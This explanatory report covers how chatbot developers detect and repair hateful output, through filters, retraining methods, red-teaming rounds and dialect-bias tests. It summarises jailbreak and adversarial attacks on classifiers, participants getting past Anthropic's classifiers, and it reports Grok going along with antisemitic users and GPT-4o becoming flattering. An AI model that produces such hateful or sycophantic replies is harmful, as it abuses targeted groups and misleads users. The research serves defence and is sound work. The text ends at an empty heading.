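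OpenAI's team instead used the existing classifier to help choose texts for people to label. They took some at random, some that the classifier rated as probably harmful, and some with scores near 0.5, where the rating was uncertain. For rare categories, this found up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random selection. At 22 times the random rate, 27,000 prompts would yield 100 threats.

The random texts are necessary because the classifier can give a coded insult a score near zero, and neither of the other searches will then select it. User flags are especially valuable because they too can point staff to a harmful reply that the filter rated as safe.

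Training on more examples of hate can also make a filter worse for the people it should protect. An early version of OpenAI's classifier labelled the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 artificial sentences to the training data, applying the same insults to groups of people and to objects, such as a black blanket, so that the classifier would learn that neither a group's name nor a negative word is hateful by itself. Its average precision on hateful content, which combines results at every possible cut-off, rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

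In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at Anthropic, tested how much a filter could learn from one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers trained a classifier on these together with harmless prompts. The classifier was an input filter, which checked users' messages before they reached the chatbot, but engineers can train an output filter in the same way.

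The success rate of attacks fell, on average across three chatbots, by 99.6 percent for further attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6 percent for altered versions that the classifier had not seen. If 240 of every 1,000 attempts had worked before, about one would still work afterwards, or about 15 with the altered versions. Filters that matched fixed character patterns did well on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones.

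The classifier rejected only slightly more harmless messages than before. The increase would probably be somewhat larger on other messages, because Peng and colleagues took the harmless training prompts from WildChat, the same collection they used for this test. The attacks also asked for harmful instructions instead of hateful text. Each altered version belonged to a kind of attack already included in the classifier's training, so the experiment did not test how well the filter would handle an entirely new kind. It also assumed that the company could recognise successful attacks afterwards, for example through user reports or slower automated checks.

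Generating more imitations helped the classifier a great deal. Markov and colleagues found that adding a large amount of unchecked artificial text made their classifier worse, but they already had a large set of carefully labelled examples, while Peng and colleagues started with almost none. Artificial examples are probably most useful in the first days after a new fault appears, before people have had time to label real ones.

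Since then, developers have also built filters from written rules. In January 2025, Anthropic described classifiers trained on artificial examples generated from a list of permitted and forbidden content. In an automated test, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent and increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. In a public challenge the following month, four participants still got past every stage within a week. This work mainly concerned chemical weapons, where the line between permitted and forbidden content is easier to draw than for hate speech.

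OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads the operator's written policy each time it judges a text. An operator can therefore cover a new coded insult by adding a paragraph to the policy, without any training. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, and that the new method is slower and needs more computing power. Better models also still raise false alarms, as GPT-5-mini did in Becker and colleagues' test.

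Even a good filter cannot make up for a bad enough instruction. Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of hateful replies, and a new line in the system prompt makes the model produce them once in 100 replies instead of once in 10,000. Users will then see five hateful replies in 10,000, five times as many as they would have seen with the old prompt and no filter. Filters also tend to miss the same thing repeatedly. If Grok uses a coded phrase in hundreds of posts and the filter does not recognise it, all of those posts will get through.

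### When a quick repair is enough

A company should nearly always start with a quick repair, because people are being harmed while it looks for the cause. Whether that repair is enough depends on where the fault is.

If an instruction caused the fault, removing the instruction fixes it. Retraining would be slower, could introduce new problems, and would leave the instruction in place. The same is true of a faulty product feature, such as Tay's "repeat after me" function, or a single web page that keeps misleading a search tool. The company can check its diagnosis by restoring the instructions it used before the fault and running both the reported conversations and new ones like them. If the abuse falls to its earlier rate, the instruction was responsible for the increase. The company should also discard any training data it collected while the instruction was live.

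A quick repair can hide a fault in the model's weights but not remove it. A filter can stop users from seeing hateful replies, and a new line in the prompt can make them rarer, but they can return when the filter fails or the prompt changes. Betley and colleagues' model, trained on insecure code, gave more hostile answers when asked to reply in a particular data format. An operator who had hidden that fault with a carefully written prompt could bring it back with a harmless-looking edit. If the same fault appears in several products that share a model but have different instructions, it is probably in the weights.

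Covering a fault can still be sensible if the fault is rare and the filter catches most cases, or if retraining will take months. The company should then describe the repair as a filter or a new instruction, not as an improvement to the model.

Many failures have both kinds of cause, and Grok's probably did. Deleting the July 7 instructions could at best make Grok behave as it had earlier that day, and it had already written that Jewish people dominated Hollywood.

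## Retraining on flagged replies

If a model's weights make it too ready to go along with antisemitic users, as Grok's probably did, new instructions and filters can only hide the problem, and the developer has to retrain the model to reduce it. Editing a system prompt takes minutes, while a round of retraining usually takes weeks, mostly spent collecting examples, checking them and testing the result.

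### The procedure and what it costs

Meta has published enough about three of its chatbots to give rough figures for each step. Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot 3x on flags left by users of its predecessor. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for the Meta AI assistant on heart emojis users had attached to its replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

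1. Collect flags. BlenderBot 3 took 15 weeks to gather about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Larger services are faster. Han and colleagues used 100,000 replies with hearts, which users give to about one reply in a thousand. A chatbot that writes 50 million replies a day would collect that many in two days.
2. Have raters check a sample. Meta paid people to judge about 23,000 BlenderBot messages, usually with three raters for each. At a minute per judgment, that is about 1,150 hours, or a week's work for 30 people.
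3. Train a reward model on the ratings. It can be much smaller than the chatbot. Xu and colleagues chose one with 400 million weights for a chatbot with 175 billion.
4. Use the reward model to label the replies that nobody rated. BlenderBot 3 had about 2.6 million of these. This step needs computing time but no human work.
5. Train the chatbot towards the good replies and away from the bad ones. Han and colleagues used 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips for one to two days per round. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, a round would cost between $18,000 and $37,000.
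6. Test the new model. At Meta, a new version of the characters' model had to pass automated checks and a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave. It then went to about 10 percent of users for a week, while another 10 percent kept the old version for comparison.
7. Release the model and start again. Meta released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, about one every five weeks.

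Xu and colleagues' results suggest that skipping the second step and relying on users' ratings alone would be a mistake, even though that step takes the most human work. A reward model trained on 1,931 paid ratings was more accurate than one trained on about 80,000 user ratings (82.5 percent against 80.7). With ten times as many paid ratings, adding all the user ratings raised accuracy by just 0.1 points. The test favoured paid ratings, but the gap in efficiency per rating is very large.

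A company can save money by using fewer raters per example. Nie and colleagues had three people choose the more engaging of two replies. On test pairs where all three agreed, a reward model trained on one randomly chosen opinion per pair was about 71 percent accurate, as was one trained only on unanimous pairs. When the test used single opinions, trained and untrained reward models scored almost the same. One rater per example may therefore be enough for training, but testing needs several. This may not hold for hateful text, because a single rater can easily miss an insult that another would recognise.

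Ratings also go out of date. One of Meta's reward models, trained on data collected up to September 2024, picked the preferred reply in 72.5 percent of test pairs from its latest batch, but only 57.2 percent from the next month's batch. Guessing would give 50 percent. So the company has to pay for new ratings in every round.

### The Cringe loss

The simplest way to use a flagged reply that contains a slur is to write a better reply and train the model to imitate that one. This makes the better reply more likely but does not directly teach the model to avoid the slur. To teach that directly, the developer needs a loss function (the penalty that training is meant to reduce) that also uses bad examples.

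Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, proposed one that works word by word. Before choosing a word, a language model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. A word's probability is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. For each word in a bad reply, the Cringe loss is

log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)).

Here s⁻ is the score of the bad word, and s⁺ is the score of an alternative. The software draws the alternative at random, according to the model's probabilities, from the model's k highest-rated words at that point, excluding the bad word. The developer chooses k. The loss is large when the bad word scores well above the alternative and close to zero when it scores well below.

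The model also trains on good replies, so the total loss is L = L₁ + αL₂. L₁ is the usual penalty, −log p, for the words of good replies, L₂ is the Cringe loss for the words of bad replies, and α sets how much the bad replies count.

Suppose only three words can follow "The new neighbours are": an insult (score 2), "friendly" (score 1) and "quiet" (score 0). A user flags the insult, and the software draws "friendly" as the alternative. The loss is log(1 + e¹), or about 1.31. Its slope with respect to the difference between the two scores is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A training step of size 1 therefore lowers the insult's score by 0.73 and raises the score of "friendly" by the same amount.

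| Word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insult | 2.00 | 67% | 1.27 | 35% |
| "friendly" | 1.00 | 24% | 1.73 | 55% |
| "quiet" | 0.00 | 9% | 0.00 | 10% |

A second step with the same alternative would reduce the insult's probability to 21 percent. It would change each score by only 0.39, because "friendly" already has the higher score. In a real model, training changes the scores by changing the weights, which also affect the replies to many other messages.

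The method works only if the model also ranks acceptable words highly. If its other top-ranked words are slurs too, training may replace one slur with another. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a reasonably good model and honest labels.

The researchers tested the loss on a small chatbot with 400 million weights by having it reply to toxic comments from Wikipedia. A classifier judged 59.4 percent of the original model's replies safe. One round of training raised that to 94.5 percent. The researchers then had the model write new replies, labelled them with the classifier, and trained on those as well, which raised the figure to 99.9 percent. The same classifier had labelled the training examples and scored the replies, but a separate check with Google's Perspective also showed a clear improvement.

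Some of the safe replies were odd. The retrained model answered one obscene message by saying it was sorry the user felt that way, asking about pets, and adding that it had a cat, none of which a safety classifier should flag.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, compare whole replies. Each training example consists of a prompt, a better reply and a worse one, and the loss for that example is

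−log σ( β log[π(g)/π₀(g)] − β log[π(b)/π₀(b)] ).

In this formula, g is the better reply and b the worse one. π is the probability the model in training gives to a reply after the prompt, and π₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the original model gives to it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β is a positive number that controls how far the model may move from the original. Training minimises the average loss over all the examples.

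At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22 and can't fall much further. With β = 0.1, it falls only to 0.63, so training keeps changing the probabilities and the model moves further from the original.

The method makes the largest changes for pairs that the model currently ranks most wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

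The two losses are closely related, because the Cringe loss can also be written as −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻). In practice, they differ mainly in the data they need. A user flag identifies a bad reply, which is enough for the Cringe loss. Direct preference optimisation also needs a better reply to the same message. Raters can write one, or the model can generate several and the reward model can pick the best.

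Nie and colleagues at Meta use direct preference optimisation on a small set of examples, between two larger stages of training, as "a small patch for urgent safety and style fixes". This is probably the closest that retraining gets to a quick response to user reports.

### BlenderBot 3x: training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

Xu and colleagues compared their methods on a version of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion weights, which took less computing to retrain than the full model. They measured quality by the share of replies that their reward model classified as good and by how closely the wording matched replies written by experts (an F1 score, here out of 100).

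Training directly on the users' own ratings raised approval only from 83.3 to 85.1 percent and lowered the match from 16.5 to 15.2. Training with the Cringe loss on the reward model's labels for all the messages raised approval to 90.4 percent and the match to 17.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from labelling replies that nobody had rated. Training the chatbot to imitate its users' messages lowered approval to 79.0 percent, which is unsurprising given how many of those messages were abusive.

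The approval figures are probably too favourable, because the reward model was scoring a chatbot trained on labels the reward model had produced. The match with experts' replies, which is more independent evidence, improved only slightly.

Safety did not improve. The researchers sorted conversations into four levels, from friendly to very hostile, and had a safety classifier judge the model's replies. At the most hostile level, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2 percent before the training to 59.8 percent after it. The drop may be due to chance. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test replies per level, and a four-point difference is not unusual in samples of that size.

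Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons: the reward model scored replies on many things besides safety, and some replies it labelled good may have been unsafe. The flags support the first explanation, because only about 4 percent of users' thumbs-downs gave "inappropriate" as the reason. A model trained on such ratings mostly learns to stay on topic and make sense.

### BlenderBot 3x: training for safety

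The researchers then added examples aimed specifically at safety.

| Training of the 3-billion-weight model | Safe replies, friendliest level | Safe replies, most hostile level | Approved by the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.2% | 64.2% | 83.3% |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels | 97.8% | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| The same labels, plus a penalty for unsafe replies | 98.0% | 64.8% | 71.3% |
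| The same labels, plus one fixed safe answer | 100% | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| The same labels, plus varied safe answers | 100% | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| The same labels, plus varied safe answers that training discourages in safe contexts | 100% | 99.6% | 90.4% |

On its own, penalising unsafe replies hardly improved safety, and the model often wrote incoherent text. Xu and colleagues think the model had too few examples of what to say about a sensitive subject, since it learned only what to avoid from the Cringe loss.

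Next, they paired each unsafe context with a fixed answer in which the model called the subject sensitive and suggested talking about something else. That made nearly all replies safe, but the model gave the answer far too often, including in harmless conversations. Varying the answer helped a lot. They used several templates and inserted a name or topic from the user's last message, so that the model could connect the answer with that message.

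The most successful version also used the safe answers as bad examples in harmless conversations, so that the model learned when not to give them. This brought approval back to 90.4 percent, and the score for matching experts' replies was 17.2, compared with 17.5 before the safety training. Adding the penalty for unsafe replies to this version raised safety at the most hostile level to 99.8 percent but lowered approval to 88.8 percent.

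To retrain a chatbot on replies flagged for slurs, a company also needs good answers to the same messages, and harmless messages that look similar. BlenderBot 3's safe answers were evasive, however. Its output filter already changed the subject when it caught an unsafe reply, and the new training taught the model to do the same thing itself. That is useful if the filter fails, but a hostile user still doesn't get a thoughtful answer.

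### BlenderBot 3x: the full model

Xu and colleagues trained the 175-billion-weight model in three rounds with the Cringe loss. They labeled the examples with both the reward model and a retrained safety classifier, and discarded good examples from users who had written unsafe messages. They do not report using the paired safe answers that had worked well in the small model.

Raters judged 1.3 percent of the original model's replies inappropriate. The figure was still 1.3 percent after one round of retraining, then 0.6 percent after two and 0.4 percent after three. Over the three rounds, the share of good replies rose from 85.3 to 94.4 percent. The conversations came from real users, but they numbered only 213, and all had safe contexts. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to someone trying to provoke it.

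Meta also put the new model on its public site. In a comparison covering 957 conversations, users marked 0.07 percent of the new model's replies as inappropriate, compared with 0.15 percent of the old model's. If the conversations were of average length, those percentages represent only about a dozen flags in total, too few to show a real difference. The new safety classifier filtered both models' replies, so the gap does not include any improvement from the filter.

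A different base model might have helped about as much. The researchers trained two of Meta's newer Llama models on the original BlenderBot 3 data, without the users' conversations, and raters found 0.6 and 0.9 percent of their replies inappropriate. But those models were much worse in other ways, and raters judged only 72 and 76 percent of their replies good.

### How much the retrained safety classifier improved

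The classifier that filtered BlenderBot 3's replies was easier to retrain than the chatbot. Its F1 score rose from 51.4 to 98.4 on data from the public service but fell from 86.2 to 78.7 on an older set of deliberately difficult messages. The score changed by less than half a point on the other three older sets. Xu and colleagues describe safety on the older sets as unaffected, which is true only of those three.

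The rise exaggerates the improvement, because the old classifier had already missed every unsafe reply in the test. If it caught 90 of every 100 unsafe replies, users would have seen only the other ten, and a test on those ten would make it look useless. Almost any new classifier trained on those misses would do better on them.

The small chatbot's safety scores have a related weakness, because the same retrained classifier was used to pick out unsafe replies for training and to test the trained model. A coded insult that the classifier missed would not be used as a bad example in training or counted against the model in the test. The 99.6 percent therefore measures how well the model learned to produce replies that this classifier labels safe. The model probably did improve, since an offer to change the subject is rarely abusive, but the remaining rate of abuse could be higher than 0.4 percent.

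The full model's results do not have this problem, because people judged the replies. However, they judged replies only in safe contexts, where abuse was already rare.

### Learning from what users write next

People make many more complaints in the conversation itself, and researchers have tried to train chatbots on them since at least 2019, when Hancock and colleagues described a "self-feeding chatbot". According to Xu and colleagues, its reward model learned from users' written responses and then labelled data for further training. Newer methods use the content of a complaint, not just whether the user was satisfied. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. In 26.5 percent of those messages, the user was trying again and giving some feedback on the previous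 reply. The researchers showed a model its unsatisfactory reply and the user's next message, had it write a new reply, and used the two replies as a pair for direct preference optimisation. To avoid learning from harmful requests, they discarded a new reply if a reward model scored it below the original. In a test with mathematics problems, where simulated users pointed out the wrong step, average accuracy rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent.

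Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewritten reply. Their method compares the probability that the model gives to each word of its own reply before and after seeing the user's next message. The training signal for word i is

Aᵢ = log[ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ],

where x is the conversation up to the reply, yᵢ is the word, y₁…yᵢ₋₁ are the words before it, and o is the user's next message. Training makes words with a positive signal more likely and words with a negative signal less likely. Suppose a model gave a slur a probability of 2 percent. If the user then objects, and the model would give the slur only 0.1 percent with that objection in view, the signal is log(0.001/0.02), or about −3.0. When the next message has nothing to do with the reply, the signal is close to zero.

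The team trained several small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that contained feedback. After training, an automated judge preferred answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model, to a reference model's 51.9 percent of the time, up from 49.3 percent. The model's score for following instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0 percent. The gains were about half as large with randomly chosen conversations, and performance on hard mathematics and coding questions fell slightly. Training another model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate the chatbots' replies in the data cut the share of its answers that the judge preferred from 37.9 to 18.9 percent.

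These gains are modest, and the main tests did not measure hateful output. If a user responds to a slur by asking for more, the model may assign the slur a higher probability after seeing that message, and training would then reinforce it. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot by itself tell benign feedback from adversarial feedback. A group of trolls could also exploit how quickly the method learns. In a simulation, the model adapted to a user's preferred style within 50 exchanges, and soon reversed itself when the user began to prefer the opposite.

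Even sincere feedback can make a model less safe. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on WildChat, found cases where a chatbot had correctly refused a request and the user complained. Han and colleagues had the same problem with hearts, because users rarely give them to refusals. Filtering out such examples hardly helped, so they added a separate reward for safety. Even so, the models they trained to earn more hearts scored lower on safety than the model trained without hearts.

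Nie and colleagues have moved away from training directly on user reactions. They built models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but they use them only to help choose among candidate replies for the training data. Trained raters provide the main reward. Meta's most recent published procedure thus relies on users to show which situations occur in practice, and mostly on paid raters to decide what counts as a good reply.

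### What leading companies disclose

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). People who have opted out can still press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and OpenAI treats the entire conversation as part of that feedback. OpenAI collects thumbs-down reports from businesses on its developer platform only if the account's owner has turned on sharing. According to the feedback form, the company may use the chat for training.

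When a Claude user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback, and may train models on it. Similar terms apply to business customers, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training*.

Under these policies, both companies may train on user reports. The policies don't specify whether a report of a slur will become a training example, which model it might affect, or whether anyone will check the result. The wording could discourage some reports, because a person who flags one abusive reply in a long private conversation must also hand over the rest of it.

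OpenAI has confirmed one specific use: the reward based on users' thumbs ratings that helped to make GPT-4o so flattering in April 2025.

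## Whether a repair holds beyond the reported cases

The obvious way to check a repair is to rerun the reported conversations and see whether the abuse is gone. xAI did this with the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's abusive replies. If the abuse recurs, the fault is not fixed, but a clean result may only mean that the model has learned to avoid those particular replies.

### Three tests of a repair

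Three tests show how far a repair reaches:

- The replay test repeats the reported inputs.
- The variation test changes the wording, the language or the group under attack, but keeps the fault the same.
- The novelty test looks for kinds of failure that nobody has reported.

Suppose users report 200 messages to which a chatbot replied by agreeing that Jewish people control the banks. The developer retrains the model on corrected replies and measures how often it writes something hateful before and after. The numbers here are invented.

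| Test | Inputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The 200 reported messages | 80% | 0% |
| Variation | 1,000 rewordings, translations, and similar claims about other groups | 40% | 10% |
| Novelty | 1,000 messages on other subjects, such as requests to mock how someone speaks | 5% | 5% |

The company could truthfully announce that it had fixed every reported case while the chatbot still wrote most of its hateful replies. Suppose it used to write 1,000 a day, of which 100 answered messages like the reported ones, 200 answered variations and 700 answered something else. If the repair stopped all of the first group, 150 of the second and none of the third, the chatbot would still write 750 hateful replies a day, only a quarter fewer than before.

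Even with a perfect replay score of 200 clean replies, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent, by the 3/n rule used earlier for rare failures.

The replay test needs only user flags, and a language model can write the variations. The novelty test is harder to set up because researchers can't list failures that nobody has seen. They have instead paid people to attack the repaired system, or left one kind of failure out of the training and checked whether the repair covers it anyway.

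### Repeated rounds of finding and fixing

The most detailed records of repair over several rounds date from 2019 to 2022 and concern classifiers like those used as output filters. These models are long obsolete, but the researchers measured how much each round improved them.

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) hired online workers to attack a classifier for offensive messages. Workers scored a point when they wrote a message that they found offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Each worker could score up to five points, with two tries for each. After every 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and had workers attack the new version.

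The average score fell from 4.56 against the original classifier to 2.56 after one round of retraining and 1.6 after two. Workers also had to write less obvious messages. None of 100 successful attacks from the first round contained profanity, compared with 13 of 100 messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. Negation appeared in 23 of the attacks and 12 of the other messages.

These attacks were also better training data than ordinary offensive messages. After three rounds, the classifier scored 67.6 out of 100 (F1) on a test of attacks and harmless messages, while a classifier trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8. This suggests that user flags may also be good training data, because a flagged reply has already got past the company's filter and so resembles a successful attack.

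The researchers then changed the task to continuing a conversation, where harmless words can be offensive, as when a chatbot agrees with an abusive remark. The average score rose to 2.89, even though the researchers had retrained the classifier three times. Another count in the paper suggests a bigger setback, with 77 percent of the workers' messages getting past the classifier, compared with 18 percent in the previous round. The score of 2.89 is hard to reconcile with the 77 percent success rate, which should give a score of about 4.7 with two tries. By either measure, repairs that had worked against isolated messages worked much less well against this new kind of attack.

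In *Learning from the Worst*, by Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), twenty trained annotators tried to fool a hate speech classifier. Over four rounds they wrote about 41,000 entries, some hateful and some harmless but easy to mistake for hate. For the last two rounds, they took ideas from real hateful content online. The classifier got 54.7 percent of entries wrong in the first round, then 34.3, 27.8 and 27.7 percent. The annotators were also improving, so these figures may understate the classifier's progress.

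Fixed test sets give a fairer comparison. The scores below are averages of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries, out of 100.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
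| Public datasets and rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

In a real experiment, retraining on the first round doubled the score on entries from that round but did not change the score on entries from the fourth. The invented example shows the same pattern.

Adding the second round raised scores on every test. That round introduced contrast pairs, in which an annotator changes an entry just enough to reverse its label, for instance by turning an attack on Muslims into "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". The pairs may explain the gain, but the annotators also had a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and the researchers weighted the second round's entries much more heavily in training. Adding the third round raised the score on the fourth-round test by only about one point.

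On HateCheck, a separate set of 29 kinds of tests for hate-speech classifiers, the classifier's accuracy rose from 60 to 95 percent over its four versions. But Vidgen and colleagues warn that their list of weaknesses resembled what HateCheck tests, so this is closer to a test of variations on known weaknesses than a test of new ones. Subtle hostility remained difficult to classify. In the fourth round, the classifier misjudged 44.5 percent of entries that expressed hate indirectly, compared with 18.3 percent of threats.

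In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research measured how long it took to find new failures in a classifier that screened fiction for violence rather than hate. A language model continued short stories, and the classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers retrained the classifier on attacks by contractors, then on automatic paraphrases of those attacks, and then on attacks that contractors wrote with a tool that suggested word changes. The average time to find a new failure rose from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with it.

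Ordinary testing would not have shown this improvement. Among 100,000 new story excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. They missed so few because the researchers had set a very strict cut-off, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless excerpts.

Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of the remaining failures were old ones that training had not fixed. The contractors' later attacks tended to involve milder or less direct injuries, but the researchers could still construct successful attacks involving blatant ones.

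Doubling the time needed to find a successful attack does not protect a public chatbot very well. If 1,000 people each attacked for an hour and succeeded at the rates for attackers without the tool, they would find about 1,400 failures instead of 3,000, and they could share the attacks that worked.

Chatbots seem to follow the same pattern as classifiers. Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021), in *SaFeRDialogues*, note that training on such attacks had made chatbots safer, but that people could still goad them into offensive statements. They trained a chatbot to respond gracefully when a user objected to an offensive remark, and the share of its responses that apologised rose from 19 to about 90 percent. They did not try to make the offensive remarks rarer, so a chatbot that apologises may seem to have improved without being any less likely to offend again.

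### Detoxification tested on unseen cases

*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a design that leaves some targeted groups out of the training data. It trains only on Vidgen and colleagues' entries about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, then tests on another dataset, ToxiGen, which also covers physical and mental disabilities. If abuse of disabled people falls as much as other abuse, the repair has carried over to a group missing from its training data. A company could copy this design by training on reports about some religions and testing on others.

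*CausalDetox* (2026) reports that detoxification carried over to another dataset. The method finds the attention heads (parts of a model that pass information between words) that contribute most to toxic text and adjusts their effect. After training on ToxiGen, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights had a toxicity score of 0.205 on a dataset of implicit hate. Steering the original model without retraining gave a score of 0.214, nearly as good.

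The paper concludes that the training "successfully unlearns generalizable toxic concepts". A lower score on a second dataset is good evidence that the repair passes a variation test, but it cannot show that the model has unlearned anything, because a model that only suppressed toxic text would get the same score.

### Suppression and removal

To tell suppression from removal, researchers have to look inside the model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this with a version of GPT-2. Part of each layer in such a model computes a sum,

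m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …,

and adds it to the model's internal state. Each v is a fixed list of numbers, stored in the weights, that makes some words more likely and others less likely. Each m is a strength that depends on the text so far. The researchers found that some of the v's promoted insults and swear words.

Training the model with direct preference optimisation on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts known to provoke very toxic text. But the vectors that promoted insults had hardly changed. Many tiny changes elsewhere in the model had instead reduced how strongly those vectors were activated.

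Suppose, as a made-up example, that one v adds 4m to the score of a slur. If training lowers m from 0.5 to 0.1, the addition falls from 2 to 0.4, and the odds of the slur against any other word fall by a factor of about five (e^1.6). Any input that pushes m back up to 0.5 restores the full effect, because v is still there. Lee and colleagues confirmed that the capacity for toxic output remained after training. They counteracted the training with a small edit to the weights, and toxicity returned to 0.458 with no loss in the quality of other text.

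Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, corrected part of this account. They repeated the training on GPT-2 and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Then, in each original model, they set only the strengths of the most toxic v's to their values after training. This reproduced 2.5 to 24 percent of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across the whole model. About half of these shifts made toxic text more likely and half made it less likely, but their net effect was to reduce toxicity.

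The correction changes where the suppression happens, but it doesn't remove what is being suppressed. In all four models, the v's were almost the same after training as before, so a developer can't confirm a repair by inspecting a few known trouble spots.

Suppression can still be a good repair. A chatbot needs to represent slurs to recognise abuse or help a moderator understand a coded insult, so removing that representation completely could make it less useful. Neither study measured how often ordinary messages undo the suppression, which is what matters to users. Lee and colleagues undid it by editing the weights, which a user of a commercial chatbot cannot do.

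### Prejudice that users cannot see

Some failures never lead to a report, because no single reply looks wrong. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied one such failure in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They took tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and versions with the same meaning in standard American English. They put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that language models gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". The sentences never mentioned race. In a separate test, they asked the models about African Americans directly.

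The two tests gave opposite results. When asked directly, GPT-4 most strongly associated African Americans with the words passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. For speakers of the dialect, the top words were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant.

An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), examines whether training with human ratings helped. It compares GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without such ratings, with its successor GPT-3.5, and scores how favourable the models' top adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2.

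| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in the dialect, race not mentioned | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The gap between the two tests more than doubled, from 0.93 to 2.08, because the direct answers improved while the change on the dialect test was small enough to be due to chance. The two models differed in other ways, so human ratings may not explain the whole improvement.

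The prejudice affected decisions in hypothetical trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence. Across the models tested, the conviction rate was 68.7 percent for texts in the dialect and 62.1 percent for texts in standard English. When the researchers stated that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7 percent of cases with dialect texts and 22.8 percent with standard English texts.

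User flags are almost useless for finding out whether a chatbot's answers are more condescending to speakers of some dialects. Someone who gets a condescending answer cannot see what the chatbot would have written to a person with a different dialect. The company has to test for the difference itself by sending pairs of messages that differ only in dialect.

Later models have the same problem. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, including intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the dialect less favourably, and the difference grew when they saw both versions side by side, and also when the researchers named the dialect. All three models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to the newest ones. The results conflict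 with Hofmann and colleagues' account, in which models are polite whenever race is explicit, though naming a dialect isn't quite the same as naming a race.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried a repair, training models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the score difference for some traits when a model rated one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to side-by-side comparisons. The tweets expressed the same things and the traits were the same, so changing how the question was asked could be enough to make the repair fail.

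Retraining against slurs could even make this prejudice worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research finding that reward models often gave lower scores to text in the dialect and were about 4 percent less accurate on it. A company that uses such a reward model to label good and bad replies may train its chatbot to avoid slurs while strengthening its prejudice against the dialect.

### Repairs that spread and last

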